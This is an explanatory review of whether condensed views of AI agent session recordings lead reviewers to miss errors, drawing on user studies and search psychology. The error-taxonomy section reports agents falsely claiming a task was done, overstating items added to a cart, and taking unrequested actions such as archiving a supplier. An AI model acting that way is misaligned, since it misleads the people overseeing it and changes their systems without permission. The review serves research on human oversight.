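# Do condensed views of AI agent session recordings hide consequential errors?

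## What is a condensed view of an agent session, and what errors could it hide?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that does tasks by reading a computer's screen and issuing mouse, keyboard or browser commands. It can fill in forms, edit a spreadsheet or place an order, and the person who asked for the work is often busy with something else while it runs. Each task leaves a session recording, stored as video or screenshots, usually with the agent's actions alongside. These recordings have become long. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a typical task took about 30 tool calls in the first version of OSWorld, a set of test tasks for such agents, and takes more than 300 in the second.

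Few people will watch 300 steps from start to finish, so several products offer a condensed view, which shows a reviewer only part of the recording or a summary of it. The omitted part could contain a consequential error, meaning a wrong value, unintended step or missing step that changes the outcome or the state of a real system. Sending a payment for the wrong amount would count, but not a typing slip that the agent corrects two seconds later.

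### What a session leaves behind

Some systems save one screenshot per step, while others capture the screen continuously or at a fixed interval. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the "session replay" for computer use is a series of screenshots, one per step, with navigation controls. *StreamEmbed* (2026), a study of how to search through screen histories, instead saved the agent's screen every five seconds. The choice matters because a screen can change between steps, for instance when a dialog box appears. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) describes a tool that samples the screen about three times a second for this reason and passes up to five of those images per step to the agent.

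The action log is a list of the commands the agent issued, recorded in real time by the surrounding software. Microsoft's version includes each action's type, screen coordinates and time. Such a log is good evidence of what the agent tried to do but weaker evidence of what happened. In an example from *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents' work, the log records an attempted edit, while reading the file shows whether the edit was saved.

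The agent also writes text about its work, such as its reasoning, closing report and agent labels (descriptions of a step or group of steps). This text can differ from the log of that work.

A reviewer who goes back to the full recording may find that it is incomplete too. Hu and colleagues observe that leading agents tend to use typed system commands instead of the mouse when they can, which leaves few or no screenshots. Microsoft lets administrators store the detailed logs without screenshots, and by default deletes those logs after seven days.

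People review session recordings for several reasons. Microsoft lists supervision, auditing and troubleshooting. Cloudflare (2026) introduced recordings for its hosted browsers because, when browser automation fails, it can be hard to understand what happened. People also check an agent's work before relying on it, and *StreamEmbed* describes an emerging workflow in which agents perform tasks and humans later verify what they did.

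Checking recordings carefully is slow. To build a test for AI judges, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026, *AgentHorizon*) collected 850 recordings of people (not agents) doing long desktop tasks. The recordings had a median of about 121 steps and averaged about 12 minutes. The firm that checked them reported 1.7 hours of first-level review for each, plus further passes. Reviewing for a benchmark is stricter than a quick look at yesterday's payments, but the gap between 12 minutes and 1.7 hours explains why a shortcut is appealing.

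### An invented example: twelve supplier payments

The following session is invented, and it will serve as the example from here on.

An agent spends 40 minutes entering 12 supplier payments in a company's accounting program. The session takes 120 steps, and the recorder saves one frame every 2 seconds, or 1,200 in total. The agent makes three errors. First, it types 1,580 instead of the 1,850 on the invoice, so the company underpays that supplier by 270. The wrong figure is visible for 8 seconds, or four frames. Second, a stray click archives a supplier, which removes it from the company's active list. Third, one payment form opens with a "repeat monthly" box already ticked, and the agent leaves it ticked, so the payment will go out again every month until someone stops it.

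### How software shortens a recording

The oldest way to condense a recording is the keyframe, a single screen image chosen to represent a stretch of it. *Work2Skill* (2026) records people's computer work so that agents can learn from it. Its recorder takes a candidate frame at a click, the end of a drag or scroll, a recognised shortcut, or a switch of window or tab. It doesn't take one at each key press, but it can take one at a pause in typing if the person has submitted the text or typed at least eight characters. The default limit is 64 keyframes per session, but frames that mark the start or end and frames the user asks for are exempt.

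Under those rules, a condensed view of the payment session could miss both the wrong amount and the ticked box. The budget allows about one frame for every two steps. The amount has only four digits, below the eight-character threshold, so it would appear only if the frame from the next click or submission captured it, and by then the next page may have replaced the form. The ticked box triggers no frame because the agent didn't interact with it, so it would appear only if another event on the same form produced one.

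A condensed view can also be selected by relevance to the task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns the user's request into a list of criteria, scores every screenshot against each criterion, and keeps the few most relevant to each. In one typical run, it reduced 47 screenshots to ten. Another AI model reads those screenshots, but the same method would work for a human reader and would have the same weakness. Because the criteria come from the request, they can miss actions the user didn't ask for, such as an accounting agent archiving a supplier. Rosset and colleagues therefore added a separate pass over the session to look for unrequested actions.

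One kind of condensed view is a trimmed video. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* describes how the company's coding agents record themselves testing software and submit the video as proof that it works. After the agent stops, Warp's software cuts the stretches when the agent was planning or idle and plays the rest at normal speed. It also adds ripples where the agent clicked, trails where it dragged, and labels for keyboard shortcuts. It labels typed text only as "typing…" to avoid leaking sensitive input.

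This design is sensible for demonstrating a new button but suits payments less well. The 1,580 would appear only as small figures in a form field, with no caption to draw attention to them, and if the agent spent most of those 8 seconds thinking, the cut would leave them on screen only briefly. Warp also stops each recording at ten minutes, so one recording would cover only the first quarter of the invented session.

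Magentic-UI, a research interface for supervising a computer-use agent, uses collapsible summaries. It first lists the plan, then describes each action under the plan step it belongs to. When the user collapses a plan step, a short summary replaces its actions. Screenshots appear in a neighbouring panel, and an icon beside an action links to the matching screenshot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which tested the interface on users, defines the trace as everything shown to a user about the agent's progress, including plan and action descriptions, summaries and screenshots.

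The last common form is a timeline of labelled steps. Steel, which runs browser sessions for agents, has a timeline with one row per meaningful activity, showing a verb, the name of the thing acted on, the page address and the time. Clicking a row moves the video to that moment. Steel's *Agent Traces* says a user can see what happened "without scrubbing through the whole recording." Steel's *Timeline and exports* says the software groups a burst of typing into a single row, such as "type into Email field". In the payment session, the row would be "type into Amount field" whether the agent typed 1,580 or 1,850. Expanding the row can show keyboard details and a thumbnail, which may reveal the wrong figure, but nothing in the row would prompt a user to expand it.

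*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much labels compress a session. It uses ten purpose-built websites whose software merges raw clicks and typing into named steps such as "create issue". Across six agents, one named step stood for between 1.5 and 2.7 interface actions. That is modest compression compared with a keyframe budget or a one-line summary, and the websites themselves supplied the names.

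In other products, the agent helps produce the view. *Introducing Browser Recording for Mastra Agents* (Scanlon, 2026) describes how Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, adds captions such as "entering email address" to the session video to explain what the agent is doing. Agents in Cursor, a coding tool, produce screenshots, videos and log references to demonstrate their own work. BrowserOS, an AI browser, instead keeps a screenshot for each captured step along with replay data, and shows a list of every action next to the replay.

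### Four kinds of consequential error

Researchers have classified agents' errors many times, mostly by cause. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) lists 11 types, and Rosset and colleagues list 24 subtypes in seven categories. Sorting errors by the evidence they leave in the recording is more useful to a reviewer, because that evidence determines which condensed views could hide them.

A step with a wrong value can look right but have the wrong content, as with the 1,580. Real agents make this error too. Hu and colleagues found one that misread a quantity and used it in an order, and Chung and colleagues show one that found the right colleague's message but reacted with the wrong emoji. Lù and colleagues created failures by pairing a recording with the instruction for a slightly different task. In an example from drawing software, the instruction called for a triangle, but the recording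 has a pentagon. Recolouring and export go as requested over the rest of the 115 steps, and the finished logo looks like competent work.

An unintended step adds an extra action to the session and often causes a side effect, which is a change the task did not ask for. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a report on training computer-use agents, defines an unsolicited side effect as any lasting modification, enrolment or addition that the user did not request. Rosset and colleagues found that an agent asked to compare delivery times for a car part also put the part in the shopping cart. The archived supplier is another example. The requested work in such a session can be flawless, so a reviewer who checks only the requested results will pass it.

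A missing step is harder to picture because it involves no action. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* gives the example of an agent that never clicks "Save". Similarly, the agent failed to untick the "repeat monthly" box. The log has no entry for an omission, so a timeline built from actions has no row for it. Any evidence is in the state of the screen.

Finally, an agent may report a result that never happened. Hu and colleagues describe an agent asked to reorder a user's usual meal. It failed to open the order history at step 3, continued anyway, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the trace listed three items as added to a food order when the cart held two. The invented session contains no error of this kind. Unlike the other three kinds of error, this one can make a condensed view actively misleading, because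 a view that consists of the agent's own summary gives the reviewer the false statement. Sun and colleagues guard against this by letting the agent's completion message prompt further checks but never establish by itself that a requirement has been met.

The kinds overlap in practice, and an agent that skips a step will often report that it did the whole job.

### Show rate and notice rate

A reviewer can miss an error because its evidence was not in the view, or because it was there and escaped attention. Two quantities keep these apart. The show rate is the chance that the evidence of an error is in the condensed view at all. The notice rate is the chance that a reviewer spots the error once its evidence is shown. Multiplying them gives the catch rate, the share of errors that review finds:

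catch rate = show rate × notice rate

Condensing a recording lowers the show rate because it leaves fewer frames, but it may make a reviewer more likely to notice the errors that are shown. A person with 60 images may look at each one more carefully than they would look at the screen forty minutes into a video. Rosset and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff for AI reviewers, which have to search for the relevant evidence among many screenshots when given all of them and risk missing it when given only the last few.

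A condensed view hides the evidence of some errors but may help a reviewer notice more of the rest. As a hypothetical example, suppose full footage shows the evidence of every error and a tired reviewer notices 40% of them, while a condensed view shows the evidence of 60%. If the reviewer notices 80% of the errors shown in the condensed view, they catch 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all errors, and in less time. If they notice only 60% of those shown, they catch 36%, fewer than with full footage. To match full footage, the share they notice must rise to the original 40% divided by the share of errors shown, which is about 67% here. If the condensed view showed the evidence of only 30% of errors, even a perfect reviewer would catch fewer than the 40% caught from full footage.

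Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off directly for long agent sessions by giving some reviewers only a condensed view and others the full recording. The evidence on each rate comes from narrower or related settings.

The show rate in the formula depends on the kind of error as well as the view. Twelve frames, one of each completed payment form, might show every wrong amount but never the archived supplier. An average over all errors would hide that difference. In views with links, such as Magentic-UI's or Steel's, the show rate covers only what is visible before the reviewer clicks anything. A reviewer who opens a link is partly returning to the full recording.

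Evidence of a mistake can also appear later in the session. Hu and colleagues traced 619 failed agent runs back to their root causes and found that the error became explicit a median of 17 steps later. In 60% of the 602 runs where the error became explicit, it did so only at the final step. A condensed view that misses the mistake may therefore still capture later evidence of it. If the payment session ended with a list of all 12 amounts, a frame of that list would show the 1,580 again.

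Whether anyone notices the error there depends on what else the reviewer can see. A payment of 1,580 looks ordinary without the invoice. When Lù and colleagues gave an AI judge the whole recording but withheld the instruction, it passed about 99% of the sessions, good and bad alike.

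## Do reviewers with a condensed view save time, and do they miss more errors?

In the user studies that come closest to this question, people with a shorter or better organised view worked somewhat faster and caught about as many wrong answers as they did without it. They also felt more confident in their verdicts, and in one study confidence rose most when they had missed an error. But in every study people could still open the full material, so the results apply to condensed views used as a starting point, not as the only material a reviewer has. The studies of finished agent runs had only 8 to 14 people each and could have been too small to detect even a large rise in missed errors.

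### How much time there is to save

For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who hand long jobs such as data analysis to agents. Most said they needed at least an hour to understand a run, and some needed two or more. One person needed 30 minutes to an hour to understand runs that lasted only 5 to 30 minutes. These are people's own estimates, and the runs produced code, plots and reports instead of screen recordings, but the estimates suggest that checking an agent's work can take longer than the work itself.

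Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, an interface that shows a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two long runs, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat workspace, with the complete transcript available in both. They said they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas and found the work much less taxing. These self-reported ratings are a poor guide to whether the researchers would have found a mistake.

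In *AgentGUI* (2026), Zhao, Sohn and colleagues timed eight people answering questions about long runs in which an agent had trained an image classifier or refined a prompt for medical exam questions. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, which has separate displays for the agent's activity, timing and commands, and 145 seconds with the agent's standard dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though the dashboard average would be about 84% without a single score of 50%. In *VideoTrail* (2026), people also answered questions about ordinary videos faster and more accurately with a hierarchical view than with YouTube.

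People knew from these questions what to look for, and those in the AgentGUI study also knew from the quiz where to look. A reviewer of the 12 supplier payments has to notice unprompted that one of the amounts is wrong, and quicker look-up may not help much with that.

### Errors that survived the ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this harder job, with 12 people in each. All worked at a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents. The first study used an unmodified version of Magentic-UI. Participants started three tasks at once, to imitate someone with other things to do, and could read the trace, chat with the agent or take over its browser.

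Many of the final results were still wrong. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart failed (the task in which the trace listed more items than the cart held), as did five of ten attempts to collect every tuna appetiser on a recipe site and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault. They include some errors that people saw but could not fix, so they overstate how many errors people missed.

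The aquarium task shows how errors got through. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one and carried on. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents have their own prices. Two participants realised this, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

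Few of the 12 participants read the trace from top to bottom. Several focused on the final result, and four checked further only if something in the output looked unlikely or wrong. This is a sensible way to save time and works for errors that make the result look odd, but it would not help with the 1,580 in the payment session. Nine participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to relate to meaningful steps, which are problems that condensed views are supposed to fix.

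Even the full trace was of limited use for the recipe task. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section, so the missing recipes never appeared on screen. A reviewer with every frame would have had to work out from the section's heading alone that there was more below. Full footage can therefore also have a low show rate when the error involves something the agent never looked at.

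### Three summaries with the full trace alongside

The second study tried three ways to shorten the trace. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined that they were returning to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers made the summaries by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
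- A requirements list ticked off the conditions that the answer had to meet and stated the assumptions behind it.

All three led to a small set of screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted. The full trace stayed at the side of the screen.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
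| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
| Requirements list | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

This table can't fairly rank the three designs, because each design was tested on its own three tasks. Two of the three tasks in each set had wrong answers, and the flowchart's two may have been harder to catch. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers decided after the sessions which tasks that answer was correct for. The times include thinking aloud, so they are longer than ordinary reviews would be. Even setting these problems aside, the results show no simple trade-off between speed and accuracy, because people with the flowchart took about two minutes longer than people with the citation summary and caught fewer wrong answers.

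This study comes closer than the others to testing a condensed view on its own, because participants seldom went back to the full trace. They did so eight times with the requirements list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary, out of about 35 trials for each. In most trials, then, people seem to have judged the agent's work from a summary and a few selected screenshots, and they missed between a third and three-fifths of the wrong answers. The study had no group that reviewed the same tasks from the full trace alone, so it is impossible to tell how many of those misses the summaries caused.

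Participants ranked the three summaries and the full Magentic-UI trace by general preference, and the full trace came last on average. Some participants also ranked the four displays by how well they supported checking, and they put the full trace first.

### The same tasks with and without the new view

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 new people and rotated the tasks between interfaces, which removes the problem of unequal tasks. Each participant judged four answers with a copy of the original Magentic-UI display and four with a new interface that added requirements, assumptions and highlights to the same trace and linked them together. Two answers in each set were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task and could use a browser freely.

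Participants gave the correct verdict in 35 of 48 trials (72.9%) with the original display and 37 of 48 (77.1%) with the new one. The averages that the researchers report for each group of trials imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. The gain came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the original display and none with the new one.

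The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. That range includes both a medium loss of accuracy and a large gain.

The evidence for a time saving is a little better. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original (g = −0.65, interval −1.54 to 0.12). But this comparison includes only 13 trials per interface, and its interval includes zero. Across all trials, the saving was 12 seconds out of 233, or 5% (g = −0.29, interval −1.95 to 1.26).

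*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports a larger saving, with software that does something closer to choosing keyframes. It selects the web pages that an agent relied on for its answer, including most but not all of the pages that matter. It reopens them as live pages with the agent's filters and search terms in place, and highlights the relevant parts in red. Fourteen people from a university each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and a chat interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces also included a step-by-step account of the agent's actions.

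Participants had to submit the correct answer within five minutes, so when the agent's answer was wrong, they had to fix the error as well as spot it. On the tasks they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the chat interface, a saving of 22%. The saving was similar across all 112 trials, including unsuccessful ones, at about 45 seconds after adjusting for differences between tasks.

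When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 trials (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) with the chat interface. Across all tasks, whether the agent was right or wrong, the figures were 82.1% and 75.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.29).

Screen recordings of the participants suggest that a good part of the time saved came from not having to rebuild web pages by hand, which is a different saving from not having to watch a long video. With the chat interface, people kept switching between the agent's answer and their own browser, and some repeated the agent's sorting and filtering one step at a time. With HANSEL, they completed 23 of their 46 successful checks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 for the chat interface.

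HANSEL also reduced checking time by less than it reduced the material to check. Across the 96 agent runs that supplied the user study's eight tasks, it cut the average number of pages by more than half, from 5.2 to 2.4, while checking time in the study fell by about a fifth. A reviewer with fewer pages still has to read the task and think about what is on them.

### How many trials a real answer would take

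Two extra successes out of 28 could easily be luck. If we treat each trial as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 percentage points worse with HANSEL to about 32 points better. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each version of Magentic-UI, and the same calculation gives an interval of about 28 points in either direction. Neither result rules out that a condensed view makes reviewers miss many more errors.

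A standard formula gives the number of trials, n, that each condition needs in order to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting the difference if it is real. With the HANSEL study's rates of 0.607 and 0.679, the result is roughly 7.85 × 0.457 ÷ 0.0052, or about 690.

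That means about 690 trials with a wrong agent answer for each interface, roughly 25 times as many as the study had. Each participant saw two wrong answers per interface, so a study with the same design would need about 345 people. It might need somewhat fewer, because each person uses both interfaces and differences in skill partly cancel out, but the study's 14 participants were far too few.

The same formula can be used in reverse to find how large a change a study of a given size can detect. If reviewers catch 61% of wrong answers with the ordinary interface, a study with 28 trials per condition has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the new view raises that rate to about 91% or lowers it to about 26%. A study of this size would probably miss a drop from 61% to 45%, which would matter a great deal to a company with thousands of payments to check.

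### Why a reasonable process was persuasive

In the study of the three summaries, half of the participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and believed the answer for that reason. Another thought they could have followed a similar process.

People compared the agent's route with the one they would have taken and looked harder if the two differed. This is a reasonable check, but it can miss a wrong value in a sensible route. In one of the HANSEL tasks, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It searched a listings site, applied the student filter and sorted by price, as most people would, but it searched in Highland Park, a different city. The summary "searched for apartments, filtered, sorted" fits both the correct run and the faulty one, just as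 "type into Amount field" fits both 1,580 and 1,850 in the payment session.

Reviewing the process does catch some errors. One participant noticed from the agent's sequence of decisions that it had skipped a criterion, whether the person who wrote a review had a child. A summary of the steps shows such an omission if it is detailed enough that the missing step would have appeared in it. Another participant said that the flowchart was not enough to find errors unless a step rested on a wrong overall assumption.

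Some participants also accepted wrong answers just because they could see supporting information for each condition, and several didn't open every screenshot when a claim had more than one. In the third study, people often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. A reviewer who added up the 12 payments could miss the wrong one in the same way, because the total and the amounts on the screen would both include it and so would agree.

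A summary based on what the result needs, instead of on what the agent did, has the advantage of showing what is missing. One participant liked the requirements list because it alone showed what the agent had been unable to find. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from its own knowledge, without a supporting web page. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for such an answer, and the empty display would warn the reviewer. For the payments, a requirement that each one go out only once could draw attention to the ticked "repeat monthly" box, if somebody thought to list that requirement.

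But the ticks on such a list can be wrong. In both studies that used requirements, the researchers marked them according to the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace falsely described as complete received a tick. Participants also found it hard to judge the list without a narrative of the run, and they went back to the full trace more often with the list than with either of the other summaries.

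### Confidence rose more clearly than accuracy

Participants in the third Magentic-UI study rated their confidence from 1 to 7 after each verdict. The averages are below, with the number of trials they imply.

| Verdict | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 (22 trials) | 4.71 (24 trials) |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 (11 trials) | 4.82 (11 trials) |
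| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 (13 trials) | 4.23 (13 trials) |

With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, but with the new interface that difference disappeared. Doubt is a natural reason to open the full recording. If reviewers feel as sure about the wrong answers they accept as about the right ones, they will often not use a link to the full recording when it would help.

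The increase for wrongly accepted answers was large (g = 0.85), but its confidence interval barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). The interval also assumes that the 22 trials were independent, although each of the 12 participants could supply more than one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent green check marks, some of which were wrong, contributed.

The HANSEL study tested a different interface and found a clearer rise in confidence, from an average of 4.82 out of 7 with the chat interface to 6.05 with HANSEL (p < 0.001). These averages combine right and wrong verdicts, and participants did slightly better with HANSEL, so part of the increase may be justified. However, Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer, without checking whether those actions were correct.

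Two interfaces from different research groups made people more confident without measurably increasing the number of wrong answers they caught. A reviewer's satisfaction with a condensed view is therefore probably weak evidence that the view works. Neither study found that the views made people worse at reviewing.

### From short questions to long sessions

These results come from much easier material than a 40-minute accounting session. The agent runs that supplied the HANSEL tasks averaged about 12 steps, a tenth as many as the payment session. In the two controlled comparisons, the agent had to find a single correct answer, such as the price of a membership or the cheapest item in a list, and participants judged whether it had. Neither comparison tested whether people would notice a side effect.

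Participants could also redo the task themselves, and many did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made the results of the two conditions more similar, because a person who works out the answer independently hardly needs either display. In the HANSEL study, participants using the chat interface began nearly a quarter of their successful checks by going straight to a browser. Redoing the work is a good way to check a museum price, but a payment that has already gone out can't be redone in the same way, and HANSEL's method of replaying the agent's actions on a live page would be risky on a payment form.

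The conditions probably also encouraged careful checking. A researcher was present throughout the HANSEL sessions, and participants knew they had to submit correct answers. Some people in the Magentic-UI study said they would put in less effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Half of the answers in each controlled comparison were wrong, which gave participants plenty of practice at finding errors. A tired employee with a queue of mostly correct sessions might catch fewer errors than these participants, with either view.

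A larger study does cover unwanted actions, but it concerns supervision while the agent is working, not the review of recordings. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants oversee agents on the live web under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person had to stay involved. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but with a weaker improvement in people's success at intervening once such an action was visible.

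What participants told the researchers helps to explain this. Whether they stepped in depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether a risky moment looked like one that needed a decision. This is a problem for the notice rate that choosing better frames would only partly solve. A condensed view of the payment session might well include the click that archived the supplier, but if that screenshot looks like the others of the accounting program, a reviewer could see it without realising that it matters.

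## How many errors do people miss when nothing is left out?

A reviewer watching the full recording could also overlook the click that archived the supplier. A fair test of a condensed view therefore compares the errors people catch using it with those they catch using the full recording. No study seems to have measured how many errors people catch in full recordings of long agent sessions. In the closest experiment, people checked an agent's code and fixed only 39% of the errors that mattered.

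In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's first attempt was correct, and in two it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two it had a "silent defect", which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. Participants could read the written requirements and the complete code, run the code on their own inputs, and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

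With a silent defect, the faulty code is visible from the start. The show rate is effectively 100%, so the share of defects that people catch measures only the notice rate. The 1,580 in the payment session is a similar error, because the accounting program accepts it and gives no warning.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has an outcome. They recognised at least four more but failed to repair them, so they noticed at least 45%. The fix rate varied widely between tasks. In one, the agent's code was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged back-to-back classes, and only one of 12 participants fixed it. In another, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 fixed it. The 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, so it is a poor estimate for other kinds of work.

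A condensed view that showed the evidence half the time would match the 8% detection rate for the merged classes if only 16% of reviewers noticed the error when it appeared. It could not match the 75% rate for the refunds even if every reviewer noticed the error when it appeared. Condensing a recording can therefore lower detection most for the errors that people would usually have found.

### Checks that could not have found the error

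In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had checked more than was compulsory. In 23 of these, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect.

In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 of those (86%) they recognised it. In the refund task, one such test was to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same person, which should give a balance of zero but didn't with the faulty code. People were much better at spotting the error in such results than in the code itself.

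A frame with 1,580 in the amount field is like the faulty code, and placing the invoice beside it makes it more like the failed refund test. A condensed view that made this comparison for the reviewer might raise the notice rate considerably, though probably not to 86%, because the participants who ran a revealing test had often thought of the risk themselves and knew what the answer should be.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Reviewers can evidently be overconfident with all the material available, as well as with displays like the redesigned Magentic-UI. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide. The sixteen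 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher on the task where they had succeeded.

They also spent longer on the defects they caught, at 10.8 minutes per task compared with 5.8 for those they missed. The longer time includes repairing the defect, and anyone who spots something odd will stay to investigate it, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes of review would have found the rest.

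Recent experience may matter too. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). That would be discouraging for anyone who reviews mostly correct sessions, since the session before a defective one will nearly always be correct. But the 11 cases came from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Across all silent defects, people fixed about the same share after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

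Participants improved more clearly after seeing, halfway through the experiment, how their first three solutions had really done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised far more of the defects. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

### What developers do when they review

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. They preferred to review the result afterwards, using rules of thumb to keep the review manageable.

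Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One looked at the plan and the end result, and said "I don't care what it does in between." Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though a silent defect doesn't make tests fail. Developers also made spot checks. One glanced at the names and inputs of new functions to see whether each was needed, and compared the agent's changes with its stated reasons. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

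Rather than take shortcuts, one developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that person to know exactly what the code did. Others reviewed established software more strictly than prototypes.

The interviews don't show how many errors these habits let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip watching. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so habits may have changed since. Still, they suggest that reviewers without a condensed view usually don't watch the whole recording carefully. A busy reviewer with 40 minutes of footage will probably skip through it, in effect condensing it by hand with no record of what was left out.

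### Rare errors are easier to miss

Two-thirds of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set began with faulty code, but an office that uses a reliable agent might see only one bad session in a hundred. Psychologists have good evidence that people miss more of what they seldom find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches in a game, where some items were even rarer. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

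There are two main explanations, and they have different consequences for condensed views. The first is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift in this direction (g = −1.80). They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The shift is probably overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. It was also larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right. Few reviewers of agent sessions get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for them. Experience doesn't seem to protect people, as the analysis found no reliable difference between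 novices and professionals such as radiologists.

The second explanation is that people stop paying attention when nothing happens. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Once the researchers accounted for the answers, the rarity of the target added little to their predictions of who would miss it. They concluded that mind wandering explains much of the effect of rarity, but probably not all of it. The experiment varied only how rare the targets were, so the link between mind wandering and misses is a correlation.

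If attention is the main problem, a shorter view should help. If reviewers are mainly reluctant to report errors, the view would have to make errors a larger share of what they see, which it can do when it happens to include the error. In the payment session, the wrong amount is visible in 4 of 1,200 frames, or 0.3%, while one such frame in a 60-frame view would be 1.7%. This might make reviewers readier to report the error, but that is only an inference. They may respond instead to how rarely a whole session contains an error, which condensing the recordings doesn't change.

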